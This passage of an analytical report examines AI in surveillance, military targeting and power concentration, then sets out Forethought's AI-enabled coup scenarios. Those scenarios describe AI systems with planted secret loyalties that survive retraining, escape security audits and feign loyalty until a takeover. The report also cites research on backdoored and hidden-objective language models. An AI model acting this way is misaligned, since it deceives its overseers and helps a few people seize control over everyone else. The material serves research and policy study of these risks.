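The purchases also affected the suppliers. Firms that won their first police contract after a quarter of above-median unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Their output rose more than that of firms with contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest, and they were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. One explanation is that police contracts give firms large amounts of video to train their software on.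 However, the number of products is a poor measure of their quality.

*AI-tocracy* comes closest to causal evidence that a state's wish for control drives AI development. It traces how a threat leads the state to buy AI, and how that purchase leads to new software. To isolate the effect of the threat, it uses changes in the weather, which affect the threat but not most other reasons for buying AI. In effect, it reverses the earlier test of whether investment falls when the threat falls, by testing whether investment rises when the threat rises across 344 Chinese prefectures.

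But the study supports only a modest version of the claim. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's AI innovation comes mainly from repression. Only 14% of the 7,837 facial recognition firms they identified won a public security contract. Police contracts in calmer places also increased firms' commercial output, so suppliers seem to benefit from having the police as a customer whether or not the police are worried about protests. The share of the government's facial recognition that goes to the police is also unclear, because the paper's contract totals imply 81% while its averages per prefecture imply 43%.

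The study, like the passages on social stability in China's 2017 AI plan, is about a state's power over its own citizens, so it is mainly relevant to the consequence claim.

### Objections to the study and to its conclusion

The weather method works only if weather affects police purchases solely through unrest. A flood, for example, might lead a city to replace its cameras even if nobody protested. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2025) uses a review of 289 studies to list 194 possible violations of the method's main assumption, and argues that such side effects are often large enough to overturn published results.

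This criticism is general, and Beraja and colleagues partly answer it. They tested whether weather alone, without unrest elsewhere in China, predicted police purchases. It did not, though it should have if storms affected purchases directly. But weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest either, so the method relies heavily on data about unrest elsewhere. The data are public, so other economists can check how much this matters.

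Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI can give autocrats secure control, because real opponents are rare. Suppose a system that is right 99% of the time scans a million people, ten of whom are opponents. It will probably catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore most alerts, which makes the system useless, or act on them, which angers people who have done nothing. If they make the system less sensitive, they miss more opponents.

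Governments can also discredit their own systems. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Iran's government installed cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent the mass uprising of January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition.

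A more accurate system would raise fewer false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic. If a system wrongly flagged 0.001% of people instead of 1%, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to 10. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than three million faces. But the police were looking for people already on a watchlist, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people. Predicting which unknown citizen will cause trouble is much harder, partly because people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

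Their argument is compatible with *AI-tocracy*. Facial recognition may discourage small local protests and still fail when people protest in many cities at once. The paper's unrest data end in 2020, two years before protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across China. Some of the deterrent effect may also come from people overestimating what the cameras can do.

### Selling surveillance abroad

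In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists found 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its trade in other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias.

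The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Exporter | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, though they are richer. China accounted for only about a quarter of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies, so many of these governments could probably find other suppliers if China stopped selling. The figures are rough because a security system for one bridge counts the same as a network for a whole city, and Beraja and colleagues know the price of only about 5% of the deals.

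China's exports of surveillance AI are weak evidence of the Chinese government's aims, since the companies selling it may simply want the money. The purchases are better evidence of the buyers' aims. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but not more of other advanced technologies. Their political institutions also tended to deteriorate at about the same time, though the imports may have been a symptom of this rather than a cause.

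### What Maven does

Armed forces publish much less about their use of AI than China publishes about its police contracts. Project Maven, one of the better-documented military programmes, began in April 2017, when the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up a team to apply AI to drone video because analysts had far more of it than they could watch.

Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, and its software marks objects that may be vehicles or weapons. Operators check the marked objects, propose some as targets and send those to a commander for approval. The system can also suggest which unit should attack. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven had more than 20,000 active users. NATO bought its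 own version that spring.

American officials have confirmed that the US military uses AI to find targets in combat. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that AI had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She was less impressed by software that recommended weapons or the order of attack, which had often done worse than people in exercises.

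*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That would be a hundredfold reduction in staff if the exercises were as demanding as the war. Bloomberg reported weaker results from the same Army corps. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. A commander might still want Maven because it can search far more images than soldiers can.

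### Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data, but he did not name the tools. He said people made the final decisions about what to shoot.

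The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that in the Iran war Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American planners had been studying Iranian targets for years, which may help explain that pace, and nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have hit without AI.

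On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American news outlets, citing unnamed officials, blamed outdated targeting data. It has not been publicly established whether AI played any part. If the reports are right, faster software would not have prevented the mistake unless it also checked how old the data was.

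In November 2023 the Israeli military confirmed it used a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly in Gaza. Earlier that year its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had said the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

In 2024, six unnamed intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that another Israeli system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, and that about 10% of the markings were known to be wrong. That error rate would mean Lavender wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

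Most claims about AI in Ukraine come from named sources, but many of these sources have a commercial interest in making them. In 2023 Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said the company was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting. The Ukrainian government has confirmed that it used facial recognition from the American company Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers. The government also promotes its own software for recognising enemy equipment in drone video, partly to attract investment.

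AI also helps some Ukrainian drones hit targets despite Russian jamming. A pilot chooses the target, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres if the radio link fails. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If so, a unit that needed five to ten drones to hit one target would need fewer than two. But the units with AI guidance may also have had better drones or pilots. Both armies can also avoid jamming more cheaply by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

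Kochavi counted targets, the Army counted staff, and Bondar estimated hits. These figures don't measure whether AI changed who won a battle or how many civilians died. An army can improve on all three and still fail to achieve its aims. To measure AI's effect on these outcomes, researchers would need to compare records from similar units with and without the software. Armed forces rarely release such records during a war.

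### Civilian uses of AI by governments

Governments also use AI for ordinary work. In 2024, American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in a public inventory that excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Nearly half supported internal work, such as searching or summarising documents. At 11 agencies that the Government Accountability Office examined, the number of uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

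The inventory cannot show whether military or civilian use is larger, because there is no comparable public list for the armed forces and the inventory counts an office chatbot and a nationwide screening system as one use each. Some uses counted as civilian are also coercive, because the inventory includes the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers use facial recognition on travellers and immigrants.

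Evidence that civilian AI works is mixed, but some of it is better than any available evidence for AI used in war. Each month, a program at the Department of Veterans Affairs identifies the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. A 2021 evaluation by John McCarthy and colleagues compared these patients with others just below the cutoff and found about 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts, but no clear effect on deaths. In Britain, civil servants in a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. However, a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the assistant made staff more productive.

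### Commercial origins

None of these uses shows why somebody paid to develop the technology. Work set out Maven's original purpose in his order. Claude can help Maven's users choose targets, but Anthropic developed it mainly for paying customers who wanted help with tasks such as writing and programming.

Much of the military AI in these cases began as a commercial product or depends on one. Google's freely available machine learning software supported early work on Maven. Ukrainian drone makers use cheap commercial processors. Clearview built its database from photographs on public websites and sold access mainly to the police. Microsoft has confirmed that it supplied the Israeli military with cloud computing and AI services during the war in Gaza.

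States have also built or funded some of this software themselves. Israeli intelligence developed some of its own targeting software, and the CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor in Palantir. In China, police contracts have helped firms produce commercial software.

AI infrastructure built for commercial use can still be hit in a war. In March 2026 Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged three of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

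## How a build-up of AI power could end in control by a few

Armed forces and police that use AI still depend on people. Officers approve the targets that Maven proposes, and Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers but did not stop hiring. The claim that AI could leave a small group in control is largely about what would happen if rulers and executives no longer needed such people. Nobody has yet used AI systems to seize a country, so the case for the claim rests on scenarios. Scenarios can't show how likely the outcome is, but they can show what would have to be true for it to happen, and there is current evidence about some of those conditions.

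### The people a ruler needs

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may protect citizens even more than elections do. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A dictator can ignore voters but still needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may let someone else take over.

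Kulveit and colleagues use *rentier states* as an example of what happens when the dependence weakens. These states live on oil or similar income instead of their citizens' taxes, and their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might behave similarly. But Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. The comparison may still understate the danger, because even the richest oil state needs human police, whom AI might replace.

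People's ability to refuse orders has often failed to stop rulers, who need only enough helpers, not a majority. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979 without AI, and Iran's government found people willing to shoot protesters in January 2026. This check works best in mature democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, attributes the rarity of coups there to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Automation would therefore remove more protection from mature democracies than from other countries.

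### Obedient AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought, a research organisation, considers AI systems far more capable than today's. These systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought identifies three risk factors that they would introduce.

One route to control by a few is AI that obeys an institution's leader and nobody else. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a company's managers reject ethical limits on the AI systems that do its engineering because the limits would slow the work, so the AI will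 do anything that is legal. Forethought expects a good deal of pressure to make military AI follow the law, but worries that a determined leader could overcome it, especially in a crisis.

Another risk factor is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But a simple trigger is much easier to build than an AI that advances one person's interests undetected for years, in situations nobody foresaw. Forethought accepted in 2025 that anyone who tried to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system would struggle to hide it from colleagues, but there may be few colleagues left to notice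 once AI does the development work.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could get further ahead of the others. Inside the leading company, executives might restrict dangerous capabilities to a few people while AI replaces the staff who once needed access. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one project might run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, giving the project the labour of 5 billion to 50 billion workers. The calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing power, the total would fall to between 5 million and 50 million workers, still several times as many people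 as Amazon employs.

### A coup, step by step

Forethought's most detailed scenario combines all three risk factors. It begins in 2030, when the American government puts Nathan Reeves, a fictional scientist, in charge of Project Prometheus.

| What happens | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| The government merges all frontier AI development into one project | Companies and Congress accept the merger and give one person broad authority |
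| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him | AI can do all of the research, and nobody insists on keeping human staff |
| His AI adviser proposes making future systems secretly loyal to him | No effective rule stops the adviser, and nobody else sees its advice |
| Each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next | The loyalty survives repeated retraining |
| Security tests find nothing | The testers' tools are much weaker than the project's |
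| The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and networks that run on this AI | One project supplies most of the forces, and they have no independent way to switch the systems off |
| Robots surround the White House, and Reeves declares himself head of state | The remaining soldiers give way, and the AI really does serve Reeves |

Reeves acts mainly from fear. He plants the loyalties because he thinks the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and he uses them when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. His motives are more like those of a defensive state than a greedy one, so careful vetting for ambition might not exclude him.

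The assumptions are connected. If AI can do all of the research, outsiders are more likely to fall behind and fail to detect the loyalties. It would therefore be wrong to multiply separate estimates for each step as though the steps were independent. However, merging the companies would take new laws or contracts, which would give opponents plenty of warning.

The last assumption may be the most doubtful, because an AI that can deceive the Pentagon can also deceive Reeves. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who distrust AI may be less willing to attempt a coup with it, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face give people reason to distrust it. Forethought replies that an AI might appear loyal until the coup had succeeded and then turn on its leader.

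Stopping Reeves would not stop every other plotter. In Forethought's other scenarios, a president hacks into the army's robots, and a chief executive with automated factories builds an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break up his company. In a third, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use and have it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. This third coup needs no robot soldiers, and it has some historical precedent, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops stayed out.

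### How long a lead lasts

Exclusive access is the part of the argument that current evidence can test best. Epoch AI found that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. It also found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. The leading company can't easily threaten anyone with a capability that its rivals will soon have.

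However, the lead can change often and still stay among a few companies. According to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, by April 2025. The comparison may also miss the most valuable capabilities, because companies don't always release them widely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

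Internal use adds to the delay. If a company uses a model privately for three months before release, and an open model matches it four months after that, the company has a seven-month lead. At today's pace, that is probably too short for a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If AI research sped up that much, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the current rate. The argument that AI could concentrate power therefore depends much more on a future acceleration than on any company's present lead.

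Open models also spread power less than one might expect from how many there are. Vincent, Prewitt and Li point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) that people may need a lot of capital to profit from these models. For example, a student and a bank can download the same model, but only the bank can afford to run 100,000 copies of it.

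### Companies, states and rivals

Power can become concentrated within a company, within a state or between states. An executive who replaces his staff with obedient AI gains control of a company, but the government can still tax the company or shut it down. A president who takes over several companies concentrates power within the state. A country might dominate all others while its own elections remained fair, but those elections would do little to protect people elsewhere.

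Measures that stop one group from concentrating power can help another group do so. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

Rivalry between states makes concentration of power at home more likely in three ways. It gives governments a reason to keep AI work secret, so fewer people can notice an abuse. It also encourages armed forces to deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly. Hegseth's order to put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" shows this pressure already exists, though the systems he was buying could not stage a coup. Finally, it strengthens the case for a merged national project like the one the U.S.-China commission recommended. Forethought opposes such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, because no comparable developer would be left to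 check the project's work. The American government had not created such a project by September 2026, when six separate companies signed the White House accord.

But rivalry also limits the concentration of power. A plotter who replaced his own country's soldiers with machines would still face foreign governments that he could not replace. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open models, which reduces American companies' control of the market.

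Between states, much depends on how growth works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares two economies on the same path, one of which started earlier. If output at time t is e^t and the leader is one period ahead, the leader's economy is always about 2.7 times as large. If growth itself speeds up, so that output is e^(t²), the ratio between them is

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

The leader's economy is then about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. An early start that would hardly matter under ordinary growth becomes overwhelming. However, the example leaves out imitation. A follower that can copy the leader's technology need not stay a full period behind.

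### Wealth and information

A small group might gain control without a coup if it became rich enough. 80,000 Hours calls this "outgrowing the world": one country or company keeps a monopoly on advanced AI until it owns nearly everything. A country that started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would take about 24 years to reach 99%. If its output doubled every year, it would take about nine. In either case, it would have to keep its technology from everyone else for the whole period, but open models now catch up in months.

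A temporary lead could still become a lasting one if the leader used it to buy things that others cannot copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions scarce minerals, the best sites for generating power, and patents. The leader might also lobby for rules that keep competitors out. 80,000 Hours adds the resources of outer space, but says it isn't clear that getting there first would bring a lasting advantage.

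Vincent and colleagues expect AI to concentrate wealth through the market for information. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A newspaper may spend months on an investigation that an AI company can summarise for its customers in seconds. The newspaper then has less reason to investigate, and more of the profit goes to whoever controls the AI. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers to bargain collectively over the use of their work. Collective bargaining could spread the profits more widely, but it would not prevent a coup.

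The other route in 80,000 Hours' account is *epistemic interference*, or damage to people's ability to understand events and act together. In its example, a company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and another company that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power for American AI, but gives up after the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told that it serves the national interest, because most of those advisers come from the two merging companies.

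This scenario is more believable than one in which a company persuades everybody of something absurd, because the advice need only lean slightly in the company's favour and fear of China makes the advice plausible. The bias could even arise by accident in training. Competition is the obvious protection, since a citizen who suspects Apex's adviser can ask another company's, but in this scenario the main suppliers merge. Journalists, universities and foreign governments would also have to miss the bias or fail to convince anyone of it.

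### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose most of their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. A company might replace workers with AI because its competitors have, a ministry might automate its decisions to save money, and voters might rely on AI to explain policies that have become too complicated to follow. Each decision would make sense to the people making it, but together they would remove companies' and governments' reasons to serve people.

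This could happen through the economy. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, so companies make what people want. People can pay for it because companies need their labour, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose that income unless governments redistributed it.

Redistribution could create a new problem. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the safety of the arrangement would then depend on the government's goodwill.

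In a mild outcome, people could be richer than today but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In a severe one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy was booming.

In either outcome, a small group might not gain the power that everyone else loses. A few owners might gain it, but it might also pass to AI-run companies and ministries that no human really directs. Gradual disempowerment therefore supports the prediction that most people will lose power more strongly than it supports the prediction that a few will gain it.

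*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A ten-year pause halfway through would give voters and courts time to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions to AI makes people permanently powerless only if they also lose any realistic way of taking those decisions back. A tax office that can return to human assessors within a month has kept control, but one that dismissed its last assessor 20 years ago might find it very hard to change course.

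Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most do no paid work and many depend on the state, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers and benefit from institutions those workers sustain. Every country so far has needed workers, so no past case can settle the question.

### The case for some concentration

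Spreading powerful AI widely has its own dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI-driven progress could make it cheaper and easier to engineer diseases deadlier than the Black Death. If a thousand groups could do this, everyone's safety would depend on the most reckless group. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety, as the race models predict, and that a single dominant country would end the risk of war between great powers.

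These benefits would come only after one side had won. Until then, each side would know it might lose everything, so it would have more reason to take risks or strike first. A sole developer would also have nobody to expose its mistakes.

Access to AI can also be set somewhere between one owner and everyone, and Forethought would vary it by capability. It would make most AI help with political strategy public, because a secret advantage in strategy is dangerous and wide access probably isn't. It would give hacking tools first to the people who secure important systems, and it would let several government bodies oversee military research without sharing the results widely. Several trusted groups could then use or inspect a dangerous system without making it available for terrorists to download.

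OpenAI's limits on Astra partly follow this approach. They keep hacking tools from criminals, but whether they also guard against a coup depends on who the testers are. A dozen of the company's own executives could not watch one another and the company the way a dozen independent organisations could.

### Safeguards and what each would block

Forethought's proposals each address particular routes to a coup.

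| Safeguard | What it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | A leader who orders AI to seize power | The law may be unclear, or the leader may change it |
| Divided command of military AI | One person directing enough robots for a coup | Approval takes time in a war |
| Audits for secret loyalties | A developer who plants them | Auditors need deep access and good tools |
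| Several suppliers of military AI | One developer controlling all the robots | The suppliers may rely on the same underlying AI |
| Shared access to strong AI | A small group with a decisive advantage | More people can misuse it |
| Oversight of weapons research | A secret private army | Ordinary factories could switch to making weapons |

Audits have some experimental support. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. This suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on the auditors' access. But the experiment did not test auditors against a developer with much better AI than their own, which is the case that worries Forethought most.

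Whether buying an army's robots from several suppliers makes a coup less likely depends on how many robots a coup needs. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of building robots with a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, the risk that the army's robots are compromised is 10%. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least two are compromised is only about 3%, and their robots would also have to be loyal to the same person. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%. If a third of the robots were enough for a coup, adding suppliers would have made the army less safe. Each supplier's share must therefore be small enough for the remaining robots to defeat it.

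Following the law would be hardest for AI in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. Developers could train the AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give those writers enormous power. They could train it to predict what a committee would decide, but the committee might then stage a coup. If the AI interpreted the rules for itself, somebody might find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing AI on a very large number of strange cases before anyone relies on it.

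A leader might also remove the safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government can punish a supplier and turn to a competitor. This suggests that contracts are less durable than Forethought hoped. It had expected them to be fairly durable because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic could also make law-following AI harder to sell to the armed forces. An AI that refuses to take part in a coup must be able to refuse an order, and a government could cite that ability as a reason to exclude its maker.

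## Surveys, company disclosures and simulation games

To judge how likely AI is to concentrate power, researchers have asked experts for their views. They have also looked for signs of concern in company reports and public opinion, and watched people play a game that simulates an AI race.

### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Specialists rated only the risks they knew well. Eighty reported expertise in power centralization and 68 in competitive dynamics, the danger that developers or states racing for advantage will release unsafe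 systems.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The panel's average for power centralization was 3.47 if governments and companies carry on as they are, just below the highest score of 3.49. An expert would average 3.47 by putting, for example, 5% on negligible harm, 10% on minor, 36% on substantial, 31% on severe and 18% on catastrophic. The panel gave power centralization an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm, falling to 11% if governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For competitive dynamics, the chance fell from 16.6% to 7%.

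The experts therefore seem to think that ordinary precautions would do more to reduce racing than to reduce concentrated power. One argued that the companies developing AI are best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes would not change this. Another thought developers could reduce racing by jointly owning an insurance company that policed them all. But the researchers deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few safety tests.

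All 272 experts, whatever their specialism, could also name up to three risks that worried them most. Power centralization came second, named by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Each risk would have received 12.5% if everyone had picked three at random. Concern about concentrated power is therefore common among these experts, but more than three-quarters did not name it.

### What the 18% measures

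The category behind the 18% combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so the figure is not the chance that a few people will take over by 2030. The experts' written reasons show how differently they understood the category. One pointed out that ten companies, mostly in AI, made up 38% of the S&P 500 share index, and claimed that their share had roughly quadrupled in five years, but the ten largest companies already made up more than a quarter of the index in 2020. Another expected big companies to squeeze out new AI laboratories, costing investors up to $10 billion. A third imagined three AI companies selling personal data to a government for surveillance, the only one of these examples that is close to political control.

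The severity scale adds to the problem. Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or causes a global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule. An authoritarian takeover that was not permanent would count only as severe, one level lower. A large financial loss could therefore rank above a successful coup of the kind Forethought describes. The $100 billion threshold is less than a seventh of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

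The 18% figure has a 95% interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. This interval reflects uncertainty about the average belief of people like those on the panel, not how well they can predict the future. The average can also hide disagreement. If 60 experts put the chance at 5% and 20 put it at 57%, the average would be 18%, even though none of them gave that figure. Power centralization was one of the risks on which the experts disagreed more, probably because there are few past cases to guide them.

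The figure may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the researchers could track invitations to 826 people, of whom only 163 took part. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

The researchers did not ask why governments and companies build AI, and few panellists had seen the reasons from the inside, since only nine said they worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. The researchers define competitive dynamics as including races for "strategic or economic advantage", which covers races for profits as well as weapons. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the consequence claim seriously, but it provides almost no evidence for or against the motive claim.

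### What companies leave out

*Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, looked for the same 24 risks in company documents. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched nearly all of them for 165 AI-related terms. A language model labelled the passages, and a person then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response.

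Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%. None of the 200 companies in the sample acknowledged power centralization as a risk. One acknowledged competitive dynamics. Because each sampled company outside the top 100 represents nine companies, the estimated share among the largest 1,000 is 0.9%.

The table compares the experts' beliefs about the four highest-scoring risks with what the 100 largest companies acknowledged. "Dangerous capabilities" are skills, such as deception or weapons design, that could enable an AI system to cause mass harm.

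| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic measures | Companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 35% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 0% |

A bank that warns about malware written with AI would count toward the 35% for weapons and cyberattacks, so that figure isn't the share of companies that admit to arming anyone.

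Companies may fail to mention power centralization for several reasons. They write annual reports mainly to tell investors what could hurt the company, whereas concentrated power would mostly hurt other people, and shareholders in a company that gained the power might benefit. A company that warned of AI concentrating power in firms like itself would also give antitrust lawyers evidence. And most large companies, such as supermarkets and oil producers, may think the subject is irrelevant to them.

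The method may explain some of the silence. A retailer's fear that its rivals will adopt AI faster does not count as acknowledging competitive dynamics, because the definition requires a race that makes unsafe systems more likely. Also, when two people independently labelled the same passages, their lists of risks overlapped by only about 48% to 64%, so some remarks about power may have been labelled as something else.

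The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was a listed company. Both have publicly discussed concentrated power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and expressed concern about a race that leaves too little time for safety. It later built some of the most powerful models in the world, so acknowledging a risk doesn't show that a company will avoid it.

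The companies' silence is therefore weak evidence about their motives, because a company seeking power and one seeking only profit would both have reason to leave the subject out. The silence matters more for the checks on power, because investors and regulators who rely on company reports would get no warning that power was becoming concentrated.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in AI. They cite a study of British rules that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. This precedent is encouraging, but companies can measure emissions in tonnes, while there is no agreed measure of how much power a company has. A similar rule for power centralization might therefore produce only boilerplate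 legal text.

### Whom the public wants in charge

Members of the public are more willing than companies to say that AI needs outside control. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries, asking, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People in China and the United States, the two main rivals, therefore seem to share a wish for rules. However, people tend to agree with survey statements, and this one doesn't mention any drawbacks of regulation. In China, where the government already regulates AI, agreeing is also the politically safe answer.

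The researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of imaginary policies to find out which ones people prefer. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones, whatever the AI was for. The preference for international rules is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is pushing governments into a race.

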